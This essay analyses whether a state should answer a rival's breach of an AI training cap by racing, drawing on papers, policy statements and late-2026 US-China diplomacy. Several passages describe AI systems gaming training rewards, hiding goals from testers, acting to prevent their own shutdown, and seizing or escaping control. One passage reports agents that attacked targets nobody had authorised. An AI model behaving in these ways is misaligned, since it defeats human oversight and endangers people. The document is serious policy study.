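# Whether answering an AI breach by racing endangers the state that answers

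## What it means to answer an AI breach in kind

States that limit dangerous weapons by agreement have to decide what to do if the other side cheats. One common answer is to respond in kind, by giving up the same restraint the other side gave up. Proposals to hold back the most capable AI systems raise the same problem, but an AI system that escaped human control might threaten everybody, including the people of the state that built it. A state that answered cheating by speeding up its own AI work could therefore add to a danger it faces itself.

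Suppose two powers agree that nobody on their territory will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing. Training is the stage at which a model acquires its abilities, and bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models. A year later, one power's intelligence service finds a data center on the other's territory training a model with far more computing than the cap allows. The government that kept to the agreement can protest and wait. It can impose sanctions, stop selling chips or sabotage the data center. Or it can lift its own cap and tell its companies to go as fast as they can.

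A breach is an act that breaks an agreed limit on AI development. The breacher is the state that commits it, and the responder is the state that must decide how to answer. Matching, or an in-kind response, means relaxing one's own restraint on the same activity. Cross-domain responses, such as sanctions, export controls and sabotage, answer the breach by other means. Racing goes further than matching, because the state develops frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) as fast as possible and accepts less safety work in order to be first. A responder could in principle match without racing, for example by raising its cap by a tenth and keeping every safety rule in place.

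A real breach would probably be less clear than this one. Outsiders can estimate computing from chips and electricity, but AI itself is hard to count the way planes or missiles are counted (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Some proposals also set no cap. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two powers agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research on its own, and slow or pause specified work when the signs appear. A party could break that promise just by disputing that a sign had appeared, and the responder would first have to settle whether a breach had occurred.

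People hold roughly three views on whether a state should match a rival's breach. Some would not match it at all. Others would match it if holding back would let the rival gain a decisive advantage. A third group cares more about threatening to match than about doing so, because a government that expects its rival to race may decide not to cheat.

### The accident that everyone fears

Developers train an AI model's behavior rather than writing it out line by line, in part by rewarding outputs that look right. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want, and Rendall and colleagues describe how capable systems often find unintended ways to collect it. Trainers can also see what a system does far better than why it does it, so good behavior in testing may not carry over to use. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It could cause harm without malice,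 as a side effect of using up resources that people need, for instance.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system, is worse. Misalignment could lead to it because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is switched off, which gives a system with the wrong goal a reason to prevent that. Whether it could succeed depends on how capable it is, so the argument mostly concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. As Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *The Manhattan Trap*, nuclear weapons need people to operate them, whereas a superintelligence could act by itself, and much of its military value would lie in that ability.

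### The self-harm argument, step by step

The argument that matching harms the responder has five steps:

1. Racing raises the chance of loss of control.
2. Loss of control harms all states, whichever of them caused it.
3. So a state that matches a breach adds to a danger that it bears itself.
4. A missile aimed at a rival does not do this to the state that aims it.
5. So matching an AI breach is unusually self-defeating.

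The claim that racing raises the danger rests partly on incentives. Katzke and Futerman, for example, expect a race to shift resources from research on control to research on capabilities. Testing the claim means checking whether developers under competitive pressure have cut safety work, and whether AI systems already misbehave in ways that greater capability would make serious.

The claim that the harm is shared is the least disputed step in the argument, at least for the worst outcomes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost" that threatens developer and rival alike, and contrasts it with nuclear weapons. The claim is less clear for smaller failures. If a system wrecked one country's power grid and did no other damage, the disaster would be national, and it would matter a great deal which country was hit.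 The claim also counts against the argument's conclusion. If the danger is shared, the breacher's race already endangers the responder, who therefore has a reason to do whatever will stop it, and some people think the threat of matching it would.

Step 3 rests on two assumptions. The first is that matching a breach turns into racing. A responder that raised its cap a little and cut no safety work might add little risk, though whether a government could keep its answer that limited is an open question. The second is that a second racer adds to the danger the first has already created, which depends on where the danger comes from. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms, and the model may also apply to the United States and China. In it, the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has run ahead of safety research. A follower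 that races but stays behind adds no risk directly, but it does add risk if it overtakes the leader or makes the leader go faster. If instead each project carries a separate chance of an accident, a second racer adds risk even when it is behind.

The missile comparison in step 4 also needs qualifying, because earlier arms races endangered the states that ran them. Rendall and colleagues find three dangers in an AI race and regard two of them, being overtaken and setting off a war, as familiar from those earlier races. The argument therefore needs a narrower distinction. An extra missile endangers its owner mostly through a rival's response, while an AI system could harm its owner without any enemy action. Weapons accidents weaken even this distinction, and sanctions usually do some harm to the country that imposes them. Only the record of other reprisals can show how much of the contrast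 holds.

### Three claims in one

The word "self-defeating" in the last step covers several claims, and a person can accept one of them and reject the rest.

The weakest claim is that matching has a downside for the responder. This follows if steps 1 to 3 hold, and many people who favor matching would accept it.

A stronger claim is that the harm from racing exceeds the benefit. The five steps don't establish this, because they don't include any benefit. The obvious one is the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first state to build superintelligence is than the second. Roussel and colleagues put it on a scale from 0, where coming second is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. They let the harm from an uncontrolled system exceed the whole value of winning safely, since extinction could be a greater loss than any strategic gain could offset.

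An example from Katzke and Futerman shows that building a superintelligence can endanger a state and still be less dangerous to it than holding back. Suppose Washington is about to build one and is 90% confident of controlling it, which leaves a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, which would end either in the same disaster or in decisive Chinese military advantage. Washington regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome rather than 20%.

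The answer flips easily, though. If Washington regards loss of control as three times as bad as Chinese dominance, and assumes that China would keep control of whatever it built, then a 10% chance of losing control outweighs a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. Washington should then hold back, even though the odds are the same as before. A breach would also change the odds. It would raise China's 20%, which favors matching, but a hurried American project might also be harder to control than a careful one, which favors holding back.

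Katzke and Futerman think that states would do better to cooperate. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint but would rather race than be the only one holding back. This gives reason to hope for an agreement, but much less hope about what follows a breach, because a state in a trust dilemma does better by defecting once the other side has defected. Anyone who argues that a state should not answer a breach in kind therefore has to show either that the situation is not a trust dilemma or that it stops being one when somebody cheats.

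The remaining claim is that matching an AI breach is the only kind of reprisal that harms the state that resorts to it. That claim doesn't settle whether a government should match a breach, which depends mostly on whether matching would do it more good than harm. Matching could be a terrible idea even if tariffs, missile deployments and weapons tests also harm the states that use them. If losing the race were bad enough, matching might be worth it even if AI is unique in this respect. Uniqueness matters more for deciding whether the government can follow the habits of earlier arms control, in which answering in kind is an ordinary option.

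### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No government faces this choice yet. The United States and China have no binding agreement limiting AI development, though talk of one grew quickly in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said the world lacked the tools to slow automated AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They also observed that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone.

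In September, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. Amodei stated that pacing does not mean halting training. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents' profits.

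Beijing did not see the proposal as friendly. Amodei had also said that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting sales of advanced chips, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A government that already withholds its best chips has less left to withhold in response to a breach, which makes matching the breach more tempting.

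Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nobody has said which incidents would call for using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House now uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, for AI in general, so the dialogue covers much more than superintelligence in the sense used above.

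The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, but the meeting produced little that anyone could enforce. China's official account included one line on AI, about improving communication and keeping the technology under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders did not want AI to be autonomous in major military actions, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called about the lowest bar imaginable. Neither government has explained how that understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the meeting, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

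The two powers partly agree on the danger. Thorbecke points out that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which Beijing released in September, adds loss of control to its list of risks. But the two powers have no cap on training runs and no agreed warning signs, so nothing either country trains this winter would count as a breach. Knowledge about how to answer a breach therefore has to come from argument, formal models, AI incidents and the history of other agreements.

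## The case against matching

Most of the published case against matching comes from people asking whether the United States should start a race to superintelligence at all, which is a slightly different question. None of them begins with a broken agreement. The literature is also small, and the philosopher Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the main papers, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it might seem. Still, their reasons are the best available, and a government that declined to match a breach would probably give them.

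### An army that could turn on its owner

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by advocates of racing, but draw a different conclusion from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, big enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

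If the United States builds a superintelligence that can defeat any army in the world and then loses control of it, the system could defeat the American army too. So the more military power someone expects from superintelligence, the worse they should expect a loss of control to be for the country that built it. This holds whatever the odds of losing control are, which Katzke and Futerman decline to estimate.

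Opponents of matching argue that if AI can give a state a decisive advantage, the state is also more likely to lose control of that AI. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up or interfere. Such a leap might come from AI that speeds up AI research, so that each system helps to build a stronger one. Engineers would then have to control systems far more powerful than any they had worked with, with very little time to invent new methods.

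The point about severity is hard to dispute once somebody accepts the military premise, but the point about likelihood is less secure. A sudden leap would make control harder, but control might still be manageable if it is an easy problem to begin with. The critique also won't persuade someone who expects superintelligence to bring only a modest military edge, although such a person has much less reason to race.

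Supporters of racing often invoke the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one first. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, explains why the comparison misleads. It likens the AI race to racing to deploy a device of unknown power "in a laboratory you cannot evacuate". A bomb that worked properly endangered its target, and the scientists understood fairly precisely what it would do. An AI project could succeed in making a superintelligence and still endanger its makers if the system had the wrong goals.

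Chinese commentators make a version of the argument too. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, wrote that the shared risks of AI would remain even if one country won the race. The article, which criticized Washington, appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. A country in second place has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down, so the article is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington cheated.

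### How racing makes an accident more likely

Racing leaves less time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate this in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of cognitive task). If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of systems stays at the frontier for half as long, so safety researchers have half as long to study it, or to use it as a research assistant, before a more dangerous generation arrives. By the time AI reaches any given level of ability, they have done less safety work than they would have without a race. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* puts the time available for safety work at only a couple of months under a plan in which American companies race ahead to beat China.

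Supporters of racing have a reasonable reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves. Researchers may learn little about controlling powerful AI from studying weak AI, and powerful AI might do much of the safety research itself. Slowing AI down would then slow safety research down too. But the arithmetic already accounts for some of this, since it compares how much work researchers can do at each level of ability rather than in each year. A lot of the work is also political rather than technical. Somebody has to keep powerful AI away from criminals, agree on terms that would give the loser of a race no reason to start a war, and prevent competing firms from handing more and more decisions to machines. Legislatures don't deliberate faster on these problems just because AI development speeds up.

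The arithmetic also assumes, less convincingly, that safety effort stays fixed. A state that doubled its speed by doubling its whole budget could double its safety staff as well. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether racing also changes how a state divides its people and money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that it would, because fierce competition rewards using both human researchers and AI systems to advance capabilities and fend off adversaries. A racing state is betting that the remaining safety problems can be solved with less labor, and nobody knows how much labor they need.

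A racing state hides its methods so that rivals can't copy them, but this secrecy also keeps out the scientists, auditors and legislators who might notice a mistake. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's paper, argues that a secret military program would also prevent the open research and broad collaboration that hard technical problems require.

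A racing state also finds it harder to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe only while developers know how to handle systems as capable as the ones they have. Much safety research consists of tests, such as those for deception or hidden goals, that could show when developers are about to pass that point. But a developer who will go ahead regardless gains little from learning that a system is dangerous. Racing therefore lowers the value of safety research that a state has already paid for. This may be the most damaging of all these effects, because it remains even if the safety budget never falls.

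Fear of losing can also loosen safeguards directly. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to make it much harder for the United States and China to do safety research together. They consider this a serious loss because joint research might succeed where agreed limits on AI failed, and would make it more likely that whoever deployed superintelligence first knew how to align it.

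Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose writing has reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington, used safety as an argument for racing in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that only a healthy lead would give democracies a margin of error, because a country that was far enough ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that the country would first have to build that lead without provoking a Chinese attack, and would then have to want to use it for safety, which they doubt the Trump administration would. A more basic problem is that a state answering a breach may have no lead to use. If its rival has been training in secret for a year, the state could find itself racing to catch up.

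### War abroad and power at home

Katzke and Futerman expect a racing state to provoke an attack as well as risk an accident. If superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, a rival that saw the project nearing completion would have to choose between accepting permanent subordination and stopping the project by force. It might hit data centers and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the racing state would not answer with all-out nuclear war. It would have to strike early, because a finished system would be too strong to attack.

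They consider three ways in which a state might race without running this risk, and find a problem with each:

- The rival might not grasp what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing either, and the main reason to race would vanish.
- The project might stay secret. But even the wartime Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that a rival could observe.
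- The rival might expect to win and so see no need to attack. But that requires a very close race, in which neither side has any margin left for safety.

A racing state gains little by building the system first if a rival can steal it. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the system starts to see bombing the data center as its best option.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail, and neither power seems likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, noting that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share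 of the world's advanced chips. These doubts seem convincing early in a race but much less so near its end.

The risk that a rival will attack is a reason not to match its breach, but that reason applies to missiles as much as to AI, since in both cases the harm comes through the rival's reaction.

The other harm would come from inside the country. Even if a state built a superintelligence, kept it under control and avoided a war, a handful of people would run the system, perhaps at a company or a security agency. It would give them the same advantage over the rest of their country, including its courts, police and soldiers, as it gave the state over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. According to AI Frontiers, one corrupt official or a sophisticated hack could be enough to turn the United States into a "techno-autocracy".

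A slower project could guard against abuse by the people operating a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman want the system to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as a good army trains its soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Deciding what those principles are and who sets them takes time and public argument. A race allows for neither, because the state would build the system quickly and in secret.

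This argument applies most clearly to democracies. Katzke and Futerman aim it at Americans who want to win the race to protect democracy from China. A one-party state has already concentrated power, although its leaders might still worry about losing it to whoever ran the system. This kind of self-harm also differs from an accident, because a government that used superintelligence to make itself permanent would benefit from the race while its citizens lost badly.

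### A race to suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence, so a country that built one would kill everyone, including its own people. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, an online companion to the book, calls AI development "a race to suicide". It suggests that people who expect states to cheat on a ban are picturing a leader who sees a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everybody. Some leaders might take that bet, but hardly any would if they thought death was close to certain.

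On those odds, the rival's behavior no longer matters to the decision. If the rival finishes a superintelligence, everyone dies, and a second project can't save anybody. If the rival fails or stops in time, a second project could kill people who would otherwise have lived. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) also argues in its subtitle that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

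Yudkowsky and Soares want other countries to threaten a determined breacher with military force, and to use it if the threat fails. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would likewise answer a violation with "Protective Actions" rather than with matching. So some of the strongest opponents of matching are also among the most willing to risk a war over a breach.

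A government could refuse to match without being nearly certain of doom. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. A government that ranks the outcomes that way will refuse to add even a modest risk of extinction, whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for self-interested states. If a state considers losing control bad enough, its best choice is to hold back even while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton but do not rely on the comparison, because they want an argument that can persuade governments that put their own security first.

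Yudkowsky and Soares reason correctly from their premise, but they hold it with far more confidence than the evidence allows. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. A government with that much doubt can't treat its own project as certain death, so it still has to compare the danger of building with the danger of holding back.

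### When the rival has already started

Opponents of racing have much weaker arguments for a government whose rival is already racing. Under Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, that government has no reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They concede that if nations can't agree to cooperate, and AGI would let its owner dominate the others, racing is one of the few ways for a nation to protect itself. But they think it is unrealistic to treat a rival as certain to race, because no government is bound to race, and each is less likely to if its rival holds back.

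A breach weakens that answer without destroying it. A secret data center that exceeds the agreed cap might be the project of a single ministry, which the leadership would shut down if confronted. Matching could then turn a limited violation into a national program, and the responder would have caused the race it feared. But if the responder confronts the leadership, gets a denial, and finds four more data centers the next spring, matching would provoke little that isn't already happening.

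The argument about time is also weaker after a breach. The breacher's project now helps set the pace. If the responder stays out, it avoids making the breacher go faster but can't win back the lost time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that most of the risks are already present when only the adversary is racing.

The reasons concerning the responder's own project hold up better. A state that stays out can leave its researchers working on safety, let outsiders inspect its laboratories and shut down a system that fails its tests. Racing puts all of this at risk, and a state that starts behind has to cut more corners to catch up. The danger of concentrated power also remains, because it comes from the people who would run the responder's own system. But a democracy would now have to weigh that danger against the chance that the breacher wins and ends its self-government from outside.

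Matching could raise or lower the responder's risk of being attacked. A breacher that expects to win has little reason to attack anyone, so a responder that stays behind may be fairly safe from a strike, though not from whatever the breacher does after winning. If the responder matched and began to close the gap, it would give the breacher a reason to strike.

Staying out might also help the responder make the breacher's project safer. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, which gives every state a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. A responder could similarly give a breacher its best safety methods. But a breacher in a hurry might ignore them,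 and a state that had stopped building frontier systems might have less to teach. Helping a government that has just cheated would also be hard to defend in public.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to reach AGI would dominate the rest, which may be an even stronger reason for restraint after a breach. If AI improves in steps, a system at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a 15-level lead could be hard to build. Catching up tends to be easier than pushing ahead, states with good spies can steal a leading model, and a desperate rival can sabotage a data center. If they are right, a breach is less of an emergency than it looks, and the state responding to it has time to try something other than racing.

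Together with the internal critique, this poses a dilemma for advocates of matching. Losing control of superintelligence would be a disaster for the state that built it if the technology brings decisive power, and coming second is bearable if it doesn't. But a government that expects decisive power and is fairly confident of keeping control, like Washington in Katzke and Futerman's example, could accept this argument and still match.

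## The case for matching a breach anyway

A government could agree that racing is dangerous and still match a breach, because holding back can also end in disaster. Hardly anyone has defended racing specifically as a response to a breach. Most people who want the United States to race want it to do so whatever China has promised, and some reject AI arms treaties altogether, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) do in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. But the arguments for racing are stronger after a breach, because critics can less easily assume that China will hold back.

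### When losing is also a disaster

In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington accepts a 10% chance of losing control rather than a 20% chance that China builds a superintelligence. A breach strengthens this reasoning. Suppose that finding the secret data center raises Washington's estimate of China's chance from 20% to 60%, and that China would keep control of whatever it built. If matching removed the Chinese threat entirely but carried a 10% chance of losing control, Washington should match unless it thought loss of control more than six times as bad as Chinese dominance. Before the breach, the threshold would have been twice as bad.

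The example favors matching, however, because in it the United States is about to finish. A responder that starts from behind might race and still lose. If matching only cut China's chance from 60% to 30%, the dividing line would fall from six to three. If the hurry also raised the risk of losing control from 10% to 30%, the line would fall to one, and Washington should hold back if it thought loss of control even slightly worse than Chinese dominance. The argument is therefore strongest for a state that is level or ahead when it discovers the breach. A state that is far behind has more to fear from losing, but matching may do less to prevent it.

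A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, explains why governments might reason this way even if they believed the technology was unsafe. Everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner benefits, so each side treats the risk as fixed and races to avoid certain defeat. The commentary calls this the "suicide region" and recommends that governments escape it by changing the rules of the competition. That advice is sensible for two governments negotiating a treaty, but less helpful to a government whose treaty partner has just broken the agreed rules.

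A better reply is that losing the race might not mean subjugation. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Fearon doubts that AI could let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single strike, because the attacker could not rehearse under real conditions, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep critical systems off any network. Without that ability, even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power.

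Mateusz (2025), in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, adds that being much stronger than another country is often not enough to control it. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted. The post comes from Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke also works, so it is not an independent second opinion on racing in general.

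These replies make total defeat seem less likely, but a responder would still have reasons to worry. A winner could bully the loser's allies or cripple its economy without governing it. The defenses Fearon lists are ones that people have thought of, and a superintelligence might find a weakness that people have missed. A state might also match a breach because it feared losing its deterrent, even if that fear was technically mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, warns that such a fear could lead a state to attack.

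### A danger already under way

The case for matching a breach is that restraint leaves most of the danger in place. A state that holds back avoids causing an accident itself, but the breacher's accidents could still harm it. If the breacher instead keeps control of its system, the state that held back has let its rival win.

How much danger remains if the responder holds back depends on how much risk a second racer adds. The case for matching also assumes that the rival really is racing, and the responder may not be sure of that. The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use to illustrate a trust dilemma show how sure it would need to be. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

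A responder that is certain its rival is racing should race too, because racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. If the responder thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is still complying, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9. With these numbers, a government should be about 89% sure that its rival is racing before it does the same.

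That threshold depends on how much mutual restraint is worth. If it were worth 3 rather than 10, the responder should race once it was more than half sure. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the better cooperation is compared with a race, the more doubt a state can tolerate before it gives up on the agreement. A single secret data center may therefore be too little evidence to justify matching.

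The argument has another limit. A state that races only because its rival is racing should stop when the rival stops, but history gives little reason to expect that. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024), points out that the Manhattan Project continued after it was obvious that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and that the Soviet Union then wanted a bomb too. A government that matched a breach would create companies, budgets and military plans that depended on the race continuing. Unless it decided beforehand what would make it stop, it could still be racing long after its rival had stopped.

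### Letting the careful side finish first

If somebody is going to build superintelligence, it seems better for the more careful state to do it. The best-known version of this argument is Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead to work on safety. A breach seems to strengthen the argument by showing that the state that kept its promise is more trustworthy than the one that hid a data center.

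Amodei defended a related strategy in a 2024 essay that Mateusz quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would get ahead by developing AI quickly and denying its adversaries chips, then use military superiority and shared benefits to bring other countries to its side. He argued that even a temporary lead could be enough. Amodei has since proposed a slowdown. Trump is the most powerful person making the argument in 2026. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports his claim that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks. The remarks it quotes include no plan for using a lead to make AI safer.

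Competition makes it hard to use a lead that way. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if their rivals did. A government might behave better than these companies, but one responding to a breach would have an additional reason to keep going. To slow down safely, it would need to know how far behind its rival was, and it would just have learned that its rival could hide a data center. An apparent lead of a year might be only two months. A cautious government could easily decide that it had no time to spare, however large its lead actually was.

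Each side can also think of itself as the careful one. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) carried a headline saying that Washington and Beijing each see the other as the problem. If each government races because it trusts itself more, both will claim to be racing for safety. A breach gives the responder some real evidence that it keeps promises better than its rival, but much weaker evidence that it would test a dangerous system more carefully when in a hurry. The responder also built its good record while it was not racing.

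Spies could wipe out the lead. Brundage judged that the leading companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state hackers. He expected other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI. A rival may not need to steal a model. Dodge and Hochberg think that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on the outputs of Western systems, although their developers prohibit this. If followers keep up this way, a state that responds to a breach by racing ahead also helps the breaching state advance. Better security would reduce this problem, but it takes time and money that a racing state would rather spend elsewhere.

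Gwern asks what the responder would do next if it overcame all this and won by a year. It could try to hack or bomb its rival's AI program, share the technology with the rival, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until the rival caught up. Advocates of racing rarely choose between these options in public. Mateusz doubts that the United States would use force, since it did not attack Moscow in the 1950s to protect its nuclear advantage, and a cyberattack on a well-defended Chinese program would be much harder than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear program that took years to prepare.

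This objection applies more strongly to a state that wants to dominate its rival than to one that only wants to avoid being dominated. A responder could match a breach just to stay close enough that the breacher couldn't dictate terms. It would need no plan for what to do after winning, because it wouldn't be trying to win. That seems the most defensible reason for matching, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of using a lead to work on safety, since a state in close second place has no lead. If the responder pulls well ahead instead, the breacher has the same reason to panic that the responder had.

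### Washington's reasons for not slowing down

The Trump administration spent the autumn of 2026 explaining why it would not slow AI down. Its reasons concern whether to accept limits at all, but they are the best available clue to how it would respond if China broke them.

The main reason was China. Superville and Tang reported that when Trump was asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more worried about the technology and wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", but he too regarded losing the lead to China as a threat to national security. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported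 that Trump and his allies dismissed the AI executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, instead told the executives that they set the pace themselves, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it. This is hard to reconcile with the president's reasoning, because if the United States can't risk letting China catch up, it can't let its own companies stop either.

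Before Xi's visit later that month, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). By November he sounded more flexible, and Reuters' headline was *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump told other leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would not let anyone "control and stifle" it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gave the adjective as "robust". The difference matters a little,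 because opposing "globalist" rules could leave room for a deal with China alone, whereas opposing "robust" ones might rule out any effective limit. Business Standard also reported that days earlier the United States had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

Trump's premises are that the winner takes everything and that the dangers are manageable. If both are true, a state should race with or without a breach. His critics mostly dispute the premises, and his public statements offer little evidence for either. As he came to accept in November that AI had dangers needing careful management, he had more need to explain how a country would manage them while trying to win.

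### Speed as a source of calm

Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, gives a different reason for going faster. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when rivals can't tell how close the other is to AGI or what it intends. She relies on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state's efforts to protect itself frighten its neighbors into arming. Between 1945 and 1962, Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles, so Kreps expects more misjudgments, and she thinks a faster, more open transition to AGI could reduce them.

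She also expects AGI to help diplomats. A government could use it to predict how a rival might interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect its own economy. If rival governments' systems made roughly similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to blunder into a war neither wanted.

A responder could borrow this argument and match openly, publishing its tests and computing use so that the breacher knew exactly what it was facing. But Kreps assumes moderate transparency on both sides, and a breacher that hid a data center has already rejected it. She acknowledges that authoritarian governments may prefer secrecy and that a state may put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stays secret, and this problem would be at its worst after a breach.

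Kreps's argument is also mainly about war. She wants AGI to be well designed and suggests that armed forces could handle its remaining errors with shared protocols, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. Such protocols might work for a system that occasionally makes a bad forecast, but they would do little about one that concealed its goals from the people checking it. Her argument therefore offers almost nothing to someone who worries mostly about loss of control, even if she is right about diplomacy.

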